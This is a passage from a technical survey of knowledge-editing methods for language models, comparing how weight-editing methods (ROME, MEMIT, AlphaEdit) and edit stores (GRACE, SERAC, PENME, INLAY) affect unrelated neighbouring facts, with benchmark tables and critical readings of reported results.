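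These results probably understate how well ROME works. The experiment used each method's published code where available, and ROME's original code contained the error described earlier. With the corrected code, GPT-J still scored 59.5% after 5,000 successive edits in tests by Gupta and colleagues, compared with 52.1% after 2,000 in this experiment.

MEMIT and AlphaEdit are easier to compare on the GPT models, because nearly all of their edits succeeded. MEMIT lost 18 points on GPT-2 XL and 19 on GPT-J, while AlphaEdit lost 12 and 8. But RECT, a simpler method that limits how much each edit can change the weights, scored close to AlphaEdit, with 65.1% on GPT-2 XL and 72.2% on GPT-J. Much of the benefit may therefore come from restraining the updates in general rather than from choosing a null space.

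Applying edits in successive batches seems to do much more harm than applying them all at once. When Liu, Xu and colleagues used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to GPT-2 XL in a single batch, the neighbourhood score fell by 4.5 points, compared with 18 in the study that used successive batches. The two studies also differ in other settings, but the gap is large. In a single batch, MEMIT computes every key and value from the original model, then solves for all the edits together. In successive batches, it computes them from a model that earlier edits have already changed, so errors can build up.

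The limits of AlphaEdit's guarantee are clearest on Llama 3, where it protected the model's general abilities much better than it protected the subjects most like the edited ones. The edits lowered the neighbour score by almost 22 points, but accuracy on zsRE, where the test questions are unrelated to the edits, was 31.9% before editing and 32.6% after. Scores on six general language tasks also held up through 3,000 edits, while the older methods' scores fell towards zero after 2,000. One would expect this from a method that protects only the directions common in its sample.

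Chen and colleagues also tried sequential editing on UniEdit. ROME's performance fell most steeply as edits accumulated, and AlphaEdit's held up much better on all three models.

### Beyond 2,000 edits

In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) repeated the CounterFact experiment with the published code and got neighbour scores within about a point of the originals. They then continued to 10,000 edits. The table again gives edit success in brackets.

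| Model | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 78.1 | 66.1 (99.5) | 51.3 (49.2) | 51.8 (48.5) |
| GPT-J | 83.4 | 75.7 (99.8) | 51.4 (48.3) | 62.2 (97.8) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.1 | 66.5 (97.5) | 46.7 (48.2) | 44.9 (47.5) |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.5 | 69.0 (99.3) | 49.5 (49.0) | 52.9 (69.4) |

Suresh and Hariharan suggest that edits may eventually use up the null space. This is plausible because AlphaEdit computes the space once from a fixed sample and is also designed to preserve all earlier edits, which leaves less and less room for new ones.

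The figures at 5,000 edits are hard to accept, though. For GPT-J, 97.8% of all 10,000 edits worked at the end of the run, so at least 4,783 of the first 5,000 must have worked then, but only about 2,400 of them worked at the halfway point. It is hard to see how 5,000 further edits to other facts could have restored the rest. All four models also scored between 48% and 49.3% on edit success at 5,000 edits, which suggests a shared fault in the evaluation or the edited weights. GPT-J's scores on general language tasks declined only gradually. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether its recovery in edit success is an artefact.

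GPT-J's neighbour score after 10,000 edits is therefore the most informative figure, because nearly all the edits had succeeded. It was 21 points below the unedited score, compared with 8 points below after 2,000 edits. Bleed kept growing in the model that AlphaEdit damaged least, but more slowly than the number of edits.

The damage after 2,000 edits also varied a lot between newer models. Qwen2.5-3B lost only 4 points on neighbours, with 99.8% of its edits successful, while Llama 3.2 1B lost 25. In Gemma 2 2B, the score fell from 86.1% to 55.2%, although only 45.3% of the edits worked. Suresh and Hariharan trace this failure to a step in Gemma that rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the token's vector. AlphaEdit's calculation assumes that the model adds the new value unchanged, so the rescaling may distort every edit. Their results for Phi-3 are of little use for measuring bleed,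 because that model scored close to chance on these tests before any editing.

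## Methods that keep edits in a separate store

Some editing methods don't change the model's weights. They keep each edit in a separate store and apply it only when a new prompt is similar enough to the one stored with the edit. If no stored edit matches, the model's output is unchanged.

A store usually applies an edit completely or not at all. ROME's rewritten matrix, by contrast, applies some fraction of the tower's edit to the Louvre, and the answer about the Louvre doesn't change if its margin is large enough. With a store, if a question about the Louvre triggers the tower's edit by mistake, the model will probably answer "Rome", however large the margin for "Paris" was. Bleed therefore depends almost entirely on how the method matches prompts to edits.

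### GRACE draws a radius around each edit

GRACE is the method that Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, proposed for making long series of edits. It attaches a list of edits to one layer of the model, and each entry has three parts:

- The key is the vector that enters the chosen layer when the model reads the edit's prompt. (ROME's keys come from inside the MLP, so the two are not the same vectors.)
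- The value is a vector that can replace the layer's output. GRACE adjusts it with 100 steps of gradient descent until the model gives the new answer.
- The radius is the distance from the key within which the edit applies.

For each new prompt, GRACE finds the nearest key by straight-line distance. If the prompt falls within that key's radius, GRACE replaces the layer's output with the key's stored value. Otherwise, the layer works as usual. In GPT-type models, GRACE replaces the output only at the prompt's last token.

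The radii change as edits arrive. An example with invented distances shows the rules, with a starting radius of 1 for every new key.

| New edit | Distance from the tower's key | What GRACE does | Tower's radius afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in Rome | | Adds a key | 1 |
| A reworded question about the tower, also answered "Rome" | 1.4 | Expands the radius | 2 |
| The Louvre is in Berlin | 1.6 | Splits the space, giving each key half the distance | 0.8 |

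GRACE adds a separate key with the full starting radius if the new prompt's distance from the nearest key is greater than that key's radius plus the starting radius. Otherwise, it expands the nearest key's radius if the answers agree and splits the space between the two if they differ.

After the second edit, a question about the Louvre would get the answer "Rome", because it lies 1.6 from the tower's key and the radius is 2. The third edit corrects this by shrinking the tower's radius, but the reworded question about the tower, at a distance of 1.4, now lies outside it and no longer gets the edited answer. Only another edit can shrink a radius. Most subjects are never edited, so they have no keys of their own and these rules don't protect them.

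The starting radius controls how far an edit reaches. When Hartvigsen and colleagues made 3,000 successive edits to a 60-million-parameter T5 model, a larger starting radius made the edits work on more unseen rewordings. They warn that it also increases interference with unrelated inputs. In their main test, 1,000 edits to the same model needed only 137 keys, and its score on ordinary questions fell from 0.72 to 0.69. Those questions were a random sample, so the small fall shows little about neighbours.

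### SERAC trains a classifier to decide

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes SERAC, a method that stores each edit as text. A small network called the scope classifier estimates the probability that each stored edit applies to a new question. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a second model reads that edit together with the question and answers. Otherwise the original model answers.

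SERAC's standard classifier turns the edit and the question into separate vectors and treats the negative of their squared distance as the log-probability that the edit applies. This probability is 0.5 at a distance of about 0.83, so SERAC, like GRACE, gives each edit a radius, but it measures distance in a space trained for deciding whether an edit applies. A slower version of the classifier processes the edit and the question together.

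Mitchell and colleagues trained the classifier on matching and non-matching pairs of edits and questions. The hard negatives were questions that were close in meaning to an edit but should not match it. For example, one edit changes the answer to what type of vessel USS Lawrence was, and the hard negative is the same question about USS Sumner. The table shows how often the classifier decided correctly for a T5 model with 770 million parameters.

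| Type of question | Correct decisions (%) |
|---|---|
| The edit applies, easy | 98.5 |
| The edit applies, hard | 85.5 |
| The edit does not apply, easy | 99.6 |
| The edit does not apply, hard | 96.7 |

The rate of false matches rose from 0.4% on easy questions to 3.3% on hard ones. A false match almost always produces a wrong answer, because the second model is much smaller than the original and answered only 4.2% of the hard unrelated questions correctly.

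On a fact-checking task, the classifier was right about only 70.6% of the hard cases in which the edit did not apply. Claims in this task can differ in a single number, such as 105,000 or 111,000 coronavirus deaths, and separate vectors for the edit and the claim may not preserve that difference. With ten edits in the store and separate vectors, SERAC changed 24.7% of the answers that should have stayed the same. The figure was 7.4% when the classifier read both texts together. Many of these claims are about the same subject as the edit, so they test precision more than they test whether an edit affects other subjects.

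### The trade-off on UniEdit

The two methods made nearly opposite errors when Chen and colleagues tested them on UniEdit. The first percentage in each cell is the score on related questions, whose answers should follow from the edit. The second is locality, the share of other answers that stayed the same.

| Method | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 28.04 / 100 | 33.04 / 100 | 51.81 / 100 |
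| GRACE | 28.00 / 99.99 | 33.16 / 99.97 | 51.89 / 99.97 |
| SERAC | 78.79 / 88.06 | 81.32 / 86.59 | 83.66 / 84.25 |
| ROME | 35.84 / 96.76 | 45.33 / 96.41 | 51.38 / 95.12 |

GRACE's locality is almost perfect, but its scores on related questions are within about 0.1 points of the unedited models' scores. It gave the new answer on more than 99% of the edits' own prompts, so the edits worked, but they hardly ever applied to any other wording. The locality score is therefore weak evidence that GRACE can tell subjects apart, because a store that matched only the exact text of each edit would do about as well.

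SERAC answered most of the related questions correctly, but it also changed 12% to 16% of the answers that should have stayed the same, more than three times as many as ROME, even though SERAC doesn't alter the model's weights. As in the earlier UniEdit results, some of these answers concern the edited subject.

SERAC's scores also depend on its training data. Chen and colleagues trained five more versions, each on only one of UniEdit's 25 fields, and these did much worse on related questions. Locality hardly varied with the training field.

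GRACE may do even worse when the model has to write out its answer. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, Singh (2026) tested 147 CounterFact edits to GPT-J and found that GRACE produced the new answer for none of them. Singh attributes this to a radius that seldom covers a paraphrase. But Chen and colleagues measured a near-perfect score on the same model, which suggests that differences in wording or scoring also contributed.

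### When the wrong prompt lies closer

A larger radius would let GRACE recognise more paraphrases, but this helps only if paraphrases lie closer to the edit than unrelated prompts do. *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* tests this assumption. The researchers sampled 500 CounterFact records and took three prompts from each: an edit, a paraphrase, and an irrelevant prompt that shared many of the edit's words. For the edit "The twin city of Pittsburgh is", the paraphrase could be "Pittsburgh is a twin city of" and the irrelevant prompt "The twin city of Portsmouth is".

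They ran the prompts through several models and recorded a vector for each prompt at the output of every layer's MLP. If a model had no special token to represent the sentence, they averaged the vectors of all the prompt's tokens. They then counted how often the irrelevant prompt was closer to the edit than the paraphrase was. In such cases, any radius that covers the paraphrase also covers the irrelevant prompt, so no radius can give the right result for both.

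At layer 2, this happened for 46% of the samples in T5-small, 10% in GPT-2 XL and 11% in Llama-2-7B. In most models, the rate fell after the first layer, rose again in the middle layers and fell slightly towards the end. The researchers chose layer 2 for their method because shared words had relatively little influence there, so the figures for GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B are close to the best case.

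They call the problem lexical bias, but shared words may not be the only cause. The irrelevant prompts are CounterFact neighbours, which also share the edited relation and the old object. Across the dataset, they shared about as many words with the edit as the paraphrases did. Their Jaccard similarity to the edit (the shared words as a fraction of all the words in either prompt) was 0.43, compared with 0.40 for the paraphrases. Word order, sentence structure and the relation itself could all bring "The twin city of Portsmouth is" close to the edit. A neighbour prompt that asked about the same relation in different words would help separate these causes.

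The problem is probably harder for GRACE in GPT-type models, because GRACE uses the prompt's last token, while the experiment mostly used averages. In the tests of RETS described earlier, neighbours were more similar to one another at that token than paraphrases were to the edit. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared the last token with the average in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and found that on CounterFact the last token was consistently worse at keeping paraphrases closer than lookalikes. Separation became more reliable in the later layers of these models, so the best layer for a store may differ between model families.

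### PENME trains a new space for the comparison

The remedy in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* is PENME (Projector Editor Networks for Model Editing). It passes the layer's vector through a small two-layer network, the projection, before measuring any distances. If d is the distance between an edit and another prompt after projection, the training loss for each pair is:

- ½d² if the other prompt is a paraphrase, which pulls the two together.
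- ½ max(0, m − d)² if it is an irrelevant prompt or a similar-looking edit, which pushes the two apart until they are at least m away from each other.

PENME stores each projected edit with its new answer and its own radius. The radius is the distance to the farthest paraphrase used in training, plus a small allowance for unseen paraphrases. At run time, PENME finds the stored edit nearest the prompt and returns its answer if the prompt is within that edit's radius.

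The researchers trained on 1,000 CounterFact samples, then repeated the distance comparison on 500 others. The share of irrelevant prompts that lay closer than the paraphrase fell to 6.4% in T5-small, 2.8% in GPT-2 XL and zero in Llama-2-7B.

They then tested whole editing methods with 2,000 CounterFact edits. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of neighbour prompts left alone, then the percentage of paraphrases that got the new answer. For PENME, a neighbour counts as left alone if no stored edit matches it.

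| Method | T5-small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 86.0 / 14.0 | 99.6 / 0.3 | 99.7 / 0.2 |
| SERAC | 52.6 / 1.0 | 66.9 / 40.8 | 37.2 / 65.1 |
| PENME | 78.7 / 80.8 | 84.7 / 87.5 | 86.9 / 90.6 |

Of the three, only PENME does well on both measures, but it still applies a stored edit to 13% of the neighbour prompts in Llama-2 and 15% in GPT-2 XL. Perfect separation within each group of three prompts doesn't prevent this, because a neighbour can also trigger one of the 1,999 other edits. For comparison, 2,000 MEMIT edits in one batch lowered GPT-2 XL's neighbourhood score by only 4.5 points, although that score doesn't count most of the errors that applying an edit to the wrong prompt would cause.

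In any method of this kind, storing more edits can raise the chance that an unrelated question matches one of them. If each of 2,000 edits had an independent 0.1% chance of matching an unrelated question, at least one would match 86% of the time. In practice, most of the risk comes from the few edits that resemble the question. PENME's scores fell slightly between 1,000 and 2,000 edits and then barely changed up to 5,000.

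A crowded store may also explain why SERAC does so poorly here. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) attributes SERAC's failure after many successive edits to catastrophic forgetting. But SERAC only adds entries to its store, and Mitchell and colleagues note that making edits one by one gives the same result as making them all at once. The more likely causes seem to be that SERAC retrieves the wrong entry, rather than losing the right one, and that its classifier had little suitable training data.

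The researchers attribute PENME's remaining misfires to radii that are too large for some edits, not to shared words. But their analysis suggests that shared words still play a part. In Llama-2, the edits that wrongly matched a prompt had a word overlap with it of about 0.27 (ROUGE-1, on a scale from 0 to 1), while the nearest edits that correctly stayed inactive had an overlap of about 0.10. Both explanations can be true, since a large radius is most likely to include prompts that resemble the edit.

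### How PENME handles unseen edits

The results above come from a projection trained and tested on the same 2,000 edits. The test prompts were new, but training had used other paraphrases and half of the irrelevant prompts for each edit. Someone who adds edits one at a time would have to retrain the projection or rely on its training on earlier edits.

To test the second option, the researchers trained the projection on 2,000 other CounterFact records, froze it, and used it for new edits from CounterFact and zsRE. The unrelated questions for zsRE came from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries.

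| Model and projection | CounterFact neighbours left alone (%) | CounterFact paraphrases (%) | zsRE unrelated questions left alone (%) | zsRE paraphrases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small, trained on the edits | 78.7 | 80.8 | 94.1 | 91.3 |
| T5-small, frozen | 78.2 | 75.6 | 61.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, trained on the edits | 84.7 | 87.5 | 95.7 | 94.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, frozen | 85.0 | 76.8 | 73.3 | 76.8 |
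| Llama-2-7B, trained on the edits | 86.9 | 90.6 | 98.7 | 96.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, frozen | 87.1 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 79.2 |

On CounterFact, the frozen projection protects neighbours as well as before but loses 5 to 11 points on paraphrases. Its learned ability to separate subjects evidently carries over to new edits with the same style of prompt.

The results are much worse on zsRE, where the frozen projection applies an edit to between 27% and 38% of the unrelated questions. These questions share hardly any words with the edits, so lexical bias can't explain the errors. CounterFact prompts are unfinished statements, while zsRE uses questions, so the projection may place unfamiliar sentence types close together. The researchers describe these results as robust, but a user who asked ordinary questions would see a wrong answer more than a quarter of the time.

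### Other ways of matching a prompt

More recent stores replace the radius with other tests. *When to Write and When to Suppress* (2026) describes one that checks whether the prompt contains the edited subject's name. A question about the Louvre that doesn't name the Eiffel Tower can't trigger an edit to the tower, however similar their vectors are. But the test would wrongly apply an edit about Paris to a question about Paris Hilton, and it would miss a question that calls the tower "the famous iron tower in Paris".

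A stricter version of the rule also requires words from the relation to appear, which would exclude many questions about Paris Hilton. But it would not help with a prompt like "The Eiffel Tower is located in Rome. The Louvre is located in", which contains both the edited subject and the relation. WISE, which stores edits in a side memory, failed on most prompts of this kind in the earlier GPT-J tests.

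Another option is to use a separate model, trained to recognise similar meanings, to compare prompts. Rizwan and colleagues found that two recent models of this type separated CounterFact's paraphrases from its lookalikes almost perfectly. The models did much worse on descriptions that differed only in an attribute, such as a colour, or in who did what to whom. Such a model should therefore be better at telling prompts about the Louvre from prompts about the tower than at telling prompts about the tower's location from prompts about its height.

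Singh's store, INLAY, uses a sentence-comparison model and has this weakness. Singh says its main unsolved problem is questions about the edited subject that involve a different relation. INLAY also made some errors on different subjects, scoring 82.3% on neighbours with 5,000 edits for Qwen2.5-7B. This doesn't contradict the result from Rizwan and colleagues, because INLAY compresses its vectors and uses a different comparison model from the two they tested. Ranking three prompts correctly is also easier than searching thousands of edits.

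*ALOE* (2026) trains its matching rule on questions that share the edit's subject but ask about another relation, and on other prompts that should not trigger the edit. This targets the error Singh describes. Both kinds of negative example are necessary because training against the edited subject's other facts alone would not protect a different subject with the same relation.

Facts with similar wording are especially difficult for these methods. *MedREK* (2025) tested RECIPE, a store that retrieves a learned prefix for each edit, on medical facts that are often worded alike but unrelated. As the batches of edits grew, the share of entries with at least one very similar counterpart rose to 51%, and RECIPE often retrieved the wrong fact.

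### Whether benchmarks test the decision to ignore an edit

A store has to detect when none of its edits applies, and Singh argues that current benchmarks can't measure this. Singh tried every action available to INLAY on 1,689 questions from three datasets. INLAY could return the stored answer, reason from the retrieved text, or ignore the edit and let the model answer. Ignoring the edit was never the only successful action, so a rule that always applied an edit did as well as choosing the best action for each question.

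The result occurred because every question asked for the new answer. Singh also tested the methods with the relevant edit removed from the store for half of the sample, so ignoring the remaining edits was sometimes the only right choice. In that test, a perfect chooser beat the fixed rule by 4.2 percentage points.

Singh's conclusion is too broad for CounterFact as a whole, because its neighbour prompts are questions on which a store should ignore the edit. INLAY's 82.3% also comes from these prompts. In the same comparison, WISE scored 100% on neighbour prompts in Qwen2.5-7B with 2,000 edits. WISE's failures on GPT-J came from a different model and test, but the contrast suggests that a perfect score on plain neighbour prompts does not guarantee a good score when the prompt also mentions the edited subject.
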